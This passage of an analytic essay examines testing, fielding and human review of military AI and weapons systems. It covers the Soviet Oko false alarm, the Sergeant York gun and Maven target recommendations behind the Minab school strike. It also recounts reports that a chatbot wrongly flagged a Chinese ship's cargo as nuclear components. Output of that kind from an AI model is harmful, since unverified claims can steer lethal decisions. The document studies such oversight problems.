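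They found that the pathway is a workable basis for frequent releases and for testing AI. It works well for cybersecurity and modular software development. The core rules are much weaker on managing training data, tracing a model's behaviour to its origins, deciding when to retrain it and noticing when its performance declines. Supplementary documents cover some of this, but each programme office has to find them and decide how they apply.

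At the airfields, this could mean that the system slowly gets worse at telling drones from light aircraft as the enemy changes its drones. The core rules would not clearly require anyone to decide beforehand how much worse it must get before engineers retest it. A good programme office would decide this anyway, but one that had to deliver next month might not, and no missing signature would show the omission.

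Lugo and Davis propose adding a route for AI within the existing pathway and building the missing controls into documents that programmes must already write. This seems sensible, because a blank box in a compulsory form is harder to overlook than advice in a separate guide. However, they studied rules and did not observe real programmes. Their list of documents also dates from November 2025, before the January strategy.

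Britain has tried to make ownership clearer. Its defence ministry's rules on dependable AI are in a directive, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, while the American tenets are in a memo that, as Czyz points out, lacks the status of a department instruction. The British ministry also has Responsible AI Senior Officers, who described their work in its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). A panel of outside experts and others has given advice and criticism since 2021.

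If a British project has no monitoring plan, someone can at least ask a senior officer about it. But the panel only advises, and the ministry wrote the report about itself. GAO's survey had limits, but it was done by auditors from outside the department, who asked project officials what they had actually done. The arrangement Britain describes looks better, but that is weak evidence that its projects do more testing.

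### Letting evidence decide

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced Project Agincourt, which is to combine the American forces' scattered drone programmes under a new Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in a letter on 19 October that "evidence will decide outcomes", according to MeriTalk. They said competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the department buys in quantity and which it cuts, and that nobody would declare a system ready on paper.

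A promise to withdraw funding from systems that test badly is in some ways better than a rule that programmes must be tested. Patriot's testers found its faults before the war in Iraq, but that did little good because too few people acted on the results. People will have a much stronger reason to correct a fault if the system loses its funding after a bad result.

A competition mainly shows which system is best, though, and the best may still not be good enough. Suppose five counter-drone systems each face 200 drones and 100 friendly aircraft. The organisers would learn quite a lot about which one hits the most drones. But if a system spared all 100 friendly aircraft, they could conclude only that its error rate was below about 1 in 34, and the airfields need a rate of 1 in 30,000. Combat provides more realistic evidence, but only after the system is in use.

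National Law Review says that a joint task force for autonomous warfare will be responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. Testers and trainers who work closely together can correct a confusing display quickly, but the task force will also be judging systems it is under pressure to deploy. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. This is not unusual, since the services already test their own weapons, but it makes an outside check more important. The office that provides that check has now lost at least half of its civilian posts.

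Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a memo of 30 November called for guidance to the forces by 4 December, talks with Congress about new powers by 31 December and a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027. The memo says that if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has. None of the milestones she reports is a test, and the October letter gave no start date for operational testing.

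Before the first competition, West and Strasiser could make their promise easier to check by publishing how many friendly aircraft each system will face and what error rate would disqualify it. They could also say now what will happen to any system that hasn't finished testing by 1 October 2027.

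## Weapons that entered service before their testing was complete

When a deadline leaves no time for testing, a government can buy or field a weapon anyway and finish testing it later. The Soviet Union may have done this with its missile-warning satellites. The United States did it with an anti-aircraft gun and a missile shield, and is sometimes accused of doing it with drones. The evidence that haste contributed to the problems is good only for the gun and the shield.

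### The Soviet warning satellites

In the early 1970s the Soviet Union began developing satellites called Oko, an old word for "eye", to detect American missiles as they took off. Soviet ground radars could see warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders at most 15 minutes to react before impact. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30 minutes.

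The sensors could pick out a burning rocket against black space but not against the Earth's surface. The satellites therefore looked at the American missile fields from the side, across the edge of the planet. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, this is probably what happened:

1. The satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up. The sun lay directly behind Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, as seen from the satellite.
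2. High clouds over the base reflected sunlight towards the satellite like a mirror. They were above most of the air that would normally have absorbed it.
3. The computer took the flashes for rocket exhaust. It reported one launch, then four more, and sent an alarm up the chain of command.

Forden and colleagues call the cloud explanation a guess, but it fits the Soviet investigators' finding. The investigators reportedly concluded that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

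The officer on duty was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a software engineer who spent most of his time improving the system's programs. His crew checked the equipment and found nothing wrong, but the satellite's visual picture showed no launch. Petrov also doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew that the new system was unreliable, so he reported the warning as a false alarm.

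He was right, but he probably did not prevent a war. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) points out that at least three more command centres stood between him and any decision. Soviet plans also called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. On a warning alone, the leadership would at most have sent a preliminary command, which made a launch possible without ordering one.

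Petrov resisted automation bias partly because the system had a poor record. An army can't rely on a poor record for protection, because officers who have learned to ignore false alarms may also ignore a real one. If sunlight had reflected off more clouds and the computer had reported a hundred launches, Petrov would have lost one of his best reasons for doubting the warning.

Sources disagree about whether haste was to blame. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), which draws mainly on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, says the system went into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. Petrov thought the investigators had tried to blame him because they did not want to admit the hardware had been rushed into service. However, the timetable in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) hardly looks hurried. Designers presented their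 plan in 1972, limited operation began in 1978, and the system went on combat duty in 1982.

Only seven of the first 13 satellites worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried a charge that blew it up if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of the first 31 destroyed themselves this way. Most likely, the programme was late and the military accepted it with known faults, as often happens with delayed programmes.

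More testing might well have caught the problem. The false alarm came nine months after the military accepted Oko, so if the system had spent its first year in shadow operation, the same alarm would have gone off and nobody would have had to treat it as an attack. But the satellites had already been in limited operation for at least four autumns, and nobody had corrected the fault. This kind of false alarm requires high cloud and an alignment of the sun, the satellite and the missile fields that occurs only near the equinox, so a hundred nights without one in January would have been almost no evidence about how the system would perform in September.

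Engineers could have found the danger with less risk by calculating when the sun would be behind each missile field and feeding the software a simulated reflection. After the alarm, they rewrote the software. The next year the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite in a different orbit so that it could always see the fields from a second angle. The false alarm killed nobody, but it created a small and unknown chance of a catastrophe.

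### The Sergeant York gun

The US Army wanted the Sergeant York, an armoured vehicle with two radar-directed guns, to protect its tanks from helicopters and low-flying jets. It planned to have the first vehicles in service by October 1983, about six and a half years after the programme began. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) reports that, to save time, the Army had two companies build competing prototypes from parts that already worked, including a tank chassis, radars and guns. The Army also mostly left the companies alone, apart from a two-day review every three months.

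The Army postponed many tests until after production had begun, including those for cold weather, durability and electromagnetic interference. It also put off fully evaluating whether its own soldiers could operate and maintain the gun.

Ford Aerospace won the contract in May 1981. The contract gave the Army three yearly options to buy guns at fixed prices, and each option came due on a calendar date, whatever the tests had shown. The fixed prices kept costs under control, but the Army could lose a good price if it waited for a test result.

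A test of the Sergeant York gun that began in November 1981 showed that the company had not corrected faults found during the competition, GAO told Congress in 1984. The Army also cancelled a seven-month reliability test because the prototype was not fit to be tested. GAO's *The Army Should Confirm Sergeant York Defense Gun's Reliability and Maintainability* (1983) asked the Army to do so before it bought more guns. The Army took up its first two options anyway and ordered 146 guns.

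Testers first tried the gun in realistic battlefield conditions in 1985, when it was in its fourth year of production. It met 141 of the 163 specifications the Army tested, but the Pentagon's testing office, which Congress had created two years earlier, judged it ineffective at air defence and unsuitable for combat. A weapon can evidently pass most of its verification and still fail validation. Ford's warranty covered the specifications but not performance in battle.

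The Army's own evaluators disagreed and thought the gun significantly better than the weapon it was to replace. The head of the testing office also wrote that the live-fire trials had "significant" limits, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985). Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger nevertheless accepted the testing office's verdict and cancelled the programme in August 1985, after Ford had delivered 64 of a planned 614 guns. The Sergeant York therefore never became ready for war. Time put the payments so far at $1.8 billion, and the Army still had no effective defence against the helicopters.

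GAO concluded that the hurried strategy had been harmful on the whole, but it could not separate the effects of the strategy from those of the gun's technical problems. The Army used proven parts without evidence that they worked together. Combining them was much harder than it expected, and would have been just as hard on any schedule.

There is better evidence that skipping tests failed to save time. The Army had too few test results to support its budget request for 1981. This contributed to the loss of that year's production money and delayed the programme by about a year and a half. When the programme was cancelled, the Army did not expect to have the gun in service before March 1987.

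Testing caught the Sergeant York's faults, and it probably could have caught them before the first order in May 1982. The prototypes may have been too immature for a full operational test, but that would have been a good reason to delay the order. Time put the cost of the final battlefield tests at $54 million, about 3 per cent of what the Pentagon had paid for the guns.

### A missile shield by 2004

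In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would begin fielding a defence against long-range missiles, with the system due to be working in 2004. Ground-launched interceptors would collide with warheads in space. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* says the reason was missiles that North Korea might later deploy, and calls for realistic tests before deployment.

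GAO found that no component due to be in place by September 2004 had flown in a test in the form to be deployed. The Missile Defense Agency, which ran the programme, had not tried the boosters in an attempted interception, and it had postponed tests at a ground facility to pay for other priorities. GAO's *Actions Are Needed to Enhance Testing and Accountability* adds that nobody had tested the system in realistic, unscripted conditions.

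GAO also recommended a real-world demonstration of Cobra Dane, an important radar, before September 2004. The department agreed but scheduled the test for the summer of 2005. GAO's *Missile Defense* lists the recommendation as implemented, which seems too favorable given the delay.

By December 2005 the agency had fielded ten of the 20 interceptors planned. According to GAO, the first stage of its whole missile-defence programme had cost about $1 billion more than the goal of $6.7 billion, mainly because the agency had to maintain what it had fielded. Because flight tests were delayed, the agency still could not verify how well the system performed. GAO found that time pressure had led the agency to depart from its usual practice of proving technology before committing to more of it. GAO's finding is the most direct evidence in any of the four cases that haste caused the problem.

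The test record has since improved slowly. In fiscal year 2003, the agency's various missile-defence tests hit half of their targets. In March 2019, it fired two of the ground-based interceptors at one target for the first time. Supporters called this a landmark, but Inside Defense reported GAO's findings that the test was 13 years late and that the system's tests had been less than 50 per cent realistic.

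The delay to that test matters because a commander would almost certainly fire several interceptors at each missile. Suppose that each has an even chance of hitting. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that at least one of four hits is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. If they miss because of a shared design flaw, the chance could stay near 50 per cent. Only tests of several interceptors together, or a good understanding of why single ones miss, can show which figure is closer. Even a single interceptor's hit rate is hard to estimate precisely from a few expensive flights. Ten hits in 20 attempts would be consistent with any rate from about 27 to 73 per cent.

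Bush's decision is easier to defend than these gaps suggest. Even an interceptor that might not work has some value to a country with no other defence, because if it misses a warhead, people are usually no worse off than they would have been without it. The same is true of an MRAP whose armour fails.

The main dangers are wasted money and false confidence. A president who thinks the missile defence system stops 94 per cent of missiles may take risks with North Korea that he would not take if he thought it stopped 50 per cent. More testing before 2004 would probably have produced a better estimate, but intercept attempts were already more than ten months behind schedule, so the estimate could not have been ready by the president's deadline.

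### Replicator and the drone boats

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous vehicles within two years. She wanted them to be "small, smart, cheap, and many". Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, writes that the programme was meant to keep pace with China, and calls its details vague and its funding uncertain. It is unconfirmed how many vehicles units had received by the deadline, so Replicator is hard to judge even by its own target.

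The best-documented failures from this period involve the US Navy's drone boats. In July 2025, one boat stalled during a test off California meant to show off the Pentagon's best drone boats. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it from the side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water, Reuters reported, citing videos. One boat came from Saronic and the other from BlackSea Technologies.

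A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea. He was rescued and declined medical attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The Pentagon paused a contract for autonomy software with another company, L3Harris.

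The evidence does not show that Replicator failed because it was rushed. The accidents happened in a wider effort to build a fleet of unmanned boats, and problems there are little evidence of problems with Replicator's other vehicles. Reuters' dozen sources described a series of setbacks, which is some evidence that the programme was troubled, but not that it skipped a test. Both accidents also happened during tests, which are meant to find faults, and the damage was small compared with what the same fault could do beside a crowded pier.

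The order of the tests deserves more criticism. Officials held a showcase with boats from two makers before they could be sure that a moving boat would avoid a stalled one. They could have checked by switching off one boat and sending another slowly towards it, or by using a floating dummy. Stalling is common enough that a short test would probably have exposed the problem. The runaway boat suggests an even simpler check, which is to make sure that a vessel cannot use its engines while being towed.

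### Early signs

Insiders could have noticed most of these signs before the failures. Some do not apply to every case, and there is little evidence about the drone boats.

| Early sign | Oko | Sergeant York | Missile defence | Drone boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date mattered more than test results | Unclear | Options to buy came due on fixed dates | The president set a deadline of 2004 | Unclear, though Replicator had a two-year deadline |
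| Important tests came after the commitment | Unclear | Realistic tests came in the fourth year of production | The radar test came after the system was due in service | No evidence |
| People already knew about serious faults | Satellites and software had failed for years | An early test showed faults that Ford had not corrected | Half of the agency's tests in fiscal 2003 missed | A towed boat had run away weeks earlier |
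| Nobody had shown that the parts worked together | Unclear | Proven parts were hard to combine | There was no test of the whole system before the deadline | Onboard and outside software did not communicate properly |
| Few outsiders could see the results | The false alarm stayed secret until the 1990s | Only a few officials followed early development | No, GAO published the gaps | The Navy and the makers declined to comment |

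GAO also found that when the Army summarized the Sergeant York tests for decision-makers, it left out some of the tests' limitations, so even officials who read the results could be misled.

The row about parts working together is probably the most useful. Managers in a hurry like to use proven components, often for good reasons, but this can make them too optimistic about the finished weapon. They can guard against this by testing a crude version of the whole system early.

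None of the signs is proof of trouble. The MRAP programme also ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing was over, and those vehicles protected troops well.

### Why four failures are a poor sample

These cases are well known because something went wrong, or nearly did, so they may make haste look more dangerous than it is. If 20 of 100 hurried programmes and 80 of 400 slower ones failed, the failure rate would be 20 per cent in both groups, but anyone who looked only at the hurried failures would see 20 cases that seemed to show the danger of haste.

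Slow programmes fail too. GAO compared the Sergeant York with seven other Army weapons, which took 12 years on average to reach service. Patriot was the slowest, at 16 years, and its later failures killed people on its own side. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes newer examples, including the long-delayed GPS control system, which the Space Force cancelled in April 2026.

Some programmes could support an argument against either haste or delay, since someone who already knows how a programme ended can usually find one or the other in it. The Army has made three attempts since 2018 to give soldiers an augmented-reality headset, and none has produced a version that it can use in combat. That record could support a case against slowness, but the Army also bought nearly 10,000 headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs and will now mostly sit in storage. The Navy's Constellation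 frigate fell years behind schedule, but the Navy had also ordered six ships before finishing the design.

A fair sample would include every programme that began in a given period, even those that worked and were forgotten. Researchers would have to define haste by something fixed at the outset, such as how much operational testing the plan allowed before the first large order. Whoever sorted the programmes into hurried and unhurried should not know how the programmes turned out. For each one, researchers would then record when units got something usable, whether it did what commanders wanted, what harm its errors caused, and what units lost while they waited.

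They would also need to compare similar programmes, rather than, say, a truck with a missile shield. Armies hurry most when a threat is urgent, and they may also choose riskier designs then, so hurried programmes could fail more often even if the hurry itself did no harm.

The biggest obstacle may be the small number of programmes. To have a four in five chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 20 and 40 per cent, researchers would need about 80 programmes of each kind. For rates of 20 and 30 per cent, they would need about 290 of each. GAO's study of the Pentagon's faster purchasing route covered 40 programmes in total. In a smaller study, researchers could still count something more common than outright failure, such as the serious faults found in each programme before and after its first large order.

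## Checking machine recommendations at the pace of a campaign

A fully tested system can still fail to do what its commander intends if people have less time to check its output in war than they had in testing. Suppose a decision-support system that recommends targets is wrong once in every 100 recommendations. During testing, officers spend an hour on each recommendation and catch nine in ten errors, so one bad target gets through per 1,000 recommendations, and the commander accepts this. On the first day of a war, the system produces 1,000 recommendations. The officers now have a few minutes for each and catch only two in ten errors, so eight bad targets get through, although the software is as accurate as it was in testing.

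In general,

expected wrong strikes = recommendations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss.

A faster campaign increases the number of recommendations, and it probably also increases the share of errors that reviewers miss.

### Fourteen minutes for each target

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could strike before they had it. That is an average of one target every 86 seconds, so ten teams sharing the work around the clock would each have had about 14 minutes per target.

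The number of teams needed is the number of targets per hour multiplied by the length of a check in hours. At 1,000 targets a day, a five-minute check takes four teams, a half-hour check takes 21 and a two-hour check takes 84. That many teams have to be on duty at all hours, so the army needs at least twice as many in total to cover the shifts.

How long a check should take depends on what it has to establish. For a building, a reviewer would want to know at least:

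- what the building is used for now, and how old the newest evidence is
- whether that evidence comes from more than one source
- who is likely to be inside or next door when the weapon arrives
- whether destroying the building serves the purpose of the operation
- whether a smaller weapon or a different hour would do less harm.

Fourteen minutes might be enough to check a missile launcher that a drone is watching in open desert, but it is unlikely to be enough for a building in a town unless someone has already done most of the checking.

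The calculation's main omission is that people have often checked targets before a campaign begins. The Jerusalem Post reports that the AI suggested targets during the planning of the attack, before the first missile was fired. If ten teams had worked twelve hours a day for the preceding month, they could have spent 3.6 hours on each target, so the 14-minute figure is not an estimate of the time anyone actually spent. The calculation also counts only the targets that American forces struck. If reviewers rejected one recommendation in five, they had to examine 1,250 to approve 1,000, which would leave ten teams 11.5 minutes for each.

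Preparation only helps if it is still correct on the day of the strike. Suppose one in 1,000 military sites becomes civilian each year. If a commander strikes 1,000 sites using seven-year-old images, about seven of them will have become civilian. With images from the past month, the expected number is less than 0.1. Spending one minute checking the age of the images can therefore prevent more errors than spending an hour studying old ones.

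### What Maven and Claude did

Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 sources of data to help commanders plan and coordinate operations, and it includes Anthropic's language model Claude. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who confirmed that American forces used Claude in the attack on Iran, despite a ban that followed a contract dispute. The Pentagon had not said exactly what the forces used it for.

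Most of what is known about Maven's tasks comes from unnamed sources. According to a Washington Post report summarised by The Decoder, the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian, also summarised there, adds that Palantir's software recommends weapons based on stocks and past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, by Lyngaas, likewise cites sources familiar with the operations who say that Claude and similar tools sift data to flag potential targets.

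These reports don't show that AI chose all 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry credit Claude with roughly that number, but the Post reported hundreds of suggestions and about 1,000 strikes. The other targets presumably came from existing lists. Defense One (2026) also cautions that reports have misunderstood the role of Claude, which is only one part of Maven.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI helps his staff get through vast amounts of information quickly and that humans make the final decisions on what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. His statement is probably true, but it would also be true if an officer approved a list of 50 targets in ten minutes. To judge the human review, we would need to know how long reviewers had, what evidence they saw and how many recommendations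 they rejected.

The evidence behind an automated legal assessment matters because a lawyer who checks only the argument will miss errors in the facts. If a database wrongly lists a school as a naval headquarters, software can produce a sound argument that attacking a naval headquarters is lawful.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies on unnamed officials who took part in the inquiry.

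The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images show that by 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. The article also cites the New York Times' finding that the imagery used was seven years old.

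The site therefore entered Maven as a Revolutionary Guard facility and came out as a recommended target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that AI contributed to the error in two ways:

- *Reliance.* Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this.
- *Compression.* In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, which included assessing how the targets fitted the operation's objectives. Maven reduced much of this work to several minutes.

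The second point concerns commander's intent, because comparing targets with objectives is the stage where someone might ask what the commander wanted from a strike. But that comparison wouldn't necessarily have exposed this error. Destroying a Revolutionary Guard naval facility fitted the objectives very well, and the mistake was thinking the school was such a facility.

Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but add that users often develop their own understanding of what a tool does. Maven may have met every requirement in its contract while its users relied on it for a check that the contract didn't require. Testers could have found this out by asking the staff which checks they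 thought the software was doing.

People could also have caught the error. Reviews by specialists in preventing civilian harm had become routine, though not mandatory. Cuts ordered by Hegseth had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one, and the team did not look at Minab. Staff can also use an optional procedure called target vetting to check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether they used it here. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

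In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed people for the strike. This fits Bloomberg's account better than its title suggests, since relying on software for a check it doesn't perform is a human error. No published evidence shows that Claude or any other model picked the school on its own, or that AI mislabeled the site. The evidence on AI's role suggests only that people relied too much on Maven and worked faster because of it, and even this comes from officials describing a report that outsiders can't read.

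The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Bills in both houses of Congress would force its release. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon has since released it.

A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime and concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The mission also examined a strike at Lamerd that killed 22 people. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises the mission's findings, reports no findings about AI's role in the Lamerd strike.

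Armies made this kind of mistake before they had Maven. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some American target data was 10 or 20 years old, and in 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after a misidentification. Faster targeting makes the same bad data more dangerous. If one record in 1,000 is wrong, an army that strikes 100 targets a day will hit a wrong one about every ten days, while an army that strikes 1,000 a day will hit about one a day and have less time to learn from each mistake.

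### The claims about Lavender

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to pick out suspected militants in Gaza. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly checking that the target was a man.

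At 20 seconds per name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 working days. The bigger worry is what the officer checks. Nearly all of the militants Lavender was meant to identify were men, so checking that a target was male would catch a few obvious mistakes but would pass any male civilian the software had wrongly marked. Spending an hour on each name would not make that check much better.

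Abraham also reported that the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. If the remaining names were similar, Lavender would have wrongly marked around 3,700 of the 37,000 people. It is useful to know that the error rate is this high, but someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable, and by Abraham's account the army decided that it was.

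The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether a person is one. It said its information systems were merely tools for analysts, who had to verify independently that each target complied with international law and the army's own orders. The denial describes what analysts were supposed to do, while the officers described what they said happened in practice, so both accounts could be partly true. Records of how long each approval took would settle much of the dispute, but no inquiry has been confirmed to have examined them.

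### The Chinese ship

Errors in a decision-support system can also start with a single question to a chatbot. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, citing four people familiar with the episode, that American forces had nearly acted on a false claim about a Chinese ship that spring, during the war with Iran. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence came from, responded to requests for comment.

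An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as components for nuclear weapons. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked at the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's error and stopped the operation.

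CNN could not establish whether the tool was a commercial chatbot or a government system. The distinction may matter less than it seems, because according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying, so the only evidence that the report was "entirely false" is the word of one of CNN's sources.

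The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Officers are accustomed to trusting a standard intelligence report, partly because an analyst once had to go through the evidence to write one. A chatbot can produce a report in the same format without that work. If the report had shown which line of the manifest supported the claim about nuclear weapons, a reader could probably have found the mistake in a few minutes.

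A claim this unusual also needs more checking than an ordinary one. Suppose that one ship in 100,000 carries parts for a nuclear weapon, and that a chatbot flags every such ship but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. If analysts ask it about 100,000 ships, it will flag about 101, of which only one carries such parts. About 99 per cent of its alarms will be false, even though it is right about 99.9 per cent of ships.

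One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". That could be an exaggeration, because a boarding would not have led straight to a war. It could have led there in steps like these:

1. American troops board the ship, and its crew resists or a Chinese warship comes to help.
2. Somebody dies, or China publicly treats the seizure as an attack.
3. The Americans find no nuclear components. They can admit the error, which is humiliating, or keep searching, which prolongs the confrontation.
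4. Each government moves ships closer to protect its own people, and each interprets the other's move as preparation for a fight.

People could stop the process at any of these steps, and governments have survived worse incidents. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, a boarding would almost certainly have caused a diplomatic incident, which is a more cautious claim. But each step is harder to reverse than the one before, and the easiest place to stop was the analyst's desk. Cargo ships are slow, so the commander could probably have waited an hour while someone read the manifest.

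According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, officials told CNN that no single set of guidelines governs how analysts use these tools, and one source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Some also said the push to adopt AI puts analysts under pressure to report faster. Training analysts to be careful may not be enough. Defense One reports that Wharton researchers found people rely on a language model's judgement even when they know it is wrong.

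### Four ways to organise the checking

A commander who receives more recommendations than her staff can properly check can cap the rate, sort the recommendations by consequence, require independent sources or audit a sample. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets for the first day, ten of them wrong, and ten teams check them around the clock, for a total of 240 team-hours. The table compares the options using invented figures for how many errors the teams catch under each.

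| Method | Time for each target | Errors caught | Targets ready on the first day | Wrong strikes in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat all targets alike | 14 minutes | 3 in 10 | About 1,000 | 7 |
| Cap the rate at 240 a day | 1 hour | 9 in 10 | About 240 | 1 |
| Sort by consequence | 48 minutes for the 200 riskiest, 6 minutes for the rest | 8 in 10 of the risky, 1 in 10 of the rest | About 1,000 | 3.4 |
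| Require an independent source | 14 minutes | 9 in 10 | About 1,000, if every target has such a source | 1 |
| Audit a random 100 | 1 hour for the sample, 9 minutes for the rest | 9 in 10 in the sample, 2 in 10 of the rest | About 1,000 | 7.3 |

The third row assumes that eight of the ten errors are among the riskiest 200 targets.

**Capping the rate** is the simplest rule to follow and inspect. The pace of the campaign then depends on the number of reviewers rather than the speed of the software. This also gives the army a reason to train more reviewers, and Shanahan said that he was already struggling to find people for targeting jobs in 2017. The drawback is delay. American planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but working through the list under the cap would take just over four days. If some of the 760 targets left over on the first day were missile launchers,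 they could kill people in the meantime. An army can avoid much of this delay by doing the checks before the war, provided that somebody rechecks anything old.

**Sorting by consequence** fits the break-even reasoning from the airfields, where an error that destroys a full transport aircraft justifies a stricter standard. A nuclear power's ship at sea would rank at the top for checking, and a radar on an empty hill would rank near the bottom. But the sorting depends on the target's label, which may be wrong. If staff had sorted the Minab site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, they might well have put it among the easy cases. It would be safer to sort by things that don't depend on the label, such as the age of the newest image, the distance to the nearest homes and whether the target can move.

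**Requiring independent sources** most directly addresses what went wrong at Minab and with the ship. If two sources are each wrong once in 100 times and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of each source's errors come from a shared origin, both will be wrong about once in 900 times. If both sources copied the same database, the second adds nothing. Analysts would have to trace each source to its origin, particularly now that a chatbot's conclusion can enter a database as a report and later appear to confirm itself.

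Software can do some of this checking. After Minab, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some. Targeting experts have also suggested automatically comparing every target with public maps. Such a check could cover all 1,000 targets and would take reviewers' time only when it found something. But it could also worsen the reliance problem if staff come to assume that an unflagged target must be correct. The main objection to a strict two-source rule is that many real targets, especially those that move or hide, will have only one source. A commander could let a senior officer make exceptions and record the reason for each.

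**Auditing a sample** is a poor way to catch a single mistaken target. If there is one school among 1,000 targets, a random sample of 100 has only a one in ten chance of including it. An audit is much better at finding a fault that many targets share. If one target in 20 depended on imagery more than five years old, the sample would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Staff could then search the list for the others and remove them until someone had checked new imagery. For this to work, the commander has to get the results before the strikes, and she should say beforehand what error rate would make her stop. Otherwise the audit can end up being used to justify the strikes, as it was in Abraham's account of Lavender.

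For a list like the one in the example, the best plan is probably to sort the targets first and require a recent, independent source for fixed sites near civilians and for anything that could start a wider war. The teams could use any remaining time to check a sample of the rest. A cap is most useful as a backstop. If half-hour checks are the minimum the commander will accept, ten teams can finish 480 in a day, and the other 520 targets should wait until the teams reach them. The commander can then make a knowing choice to ask for more teams, drop less important targets or accept the delay.

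## Updating, monitoring and withdrawing systems already in use

Measurements of a system's performance apply only to the version that was measured. If the airfield system makes no errors in 89,871 exposures, that supports the claim that it fires wrongly less than once in 30,000. If the company then delivers a new version, those exposures tested software the airfields no longer use. The officers who check the system's output have also learned which decisions to doubt, and some of that knowledge may be wrong for the new version.

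### Why a new version can void old tests

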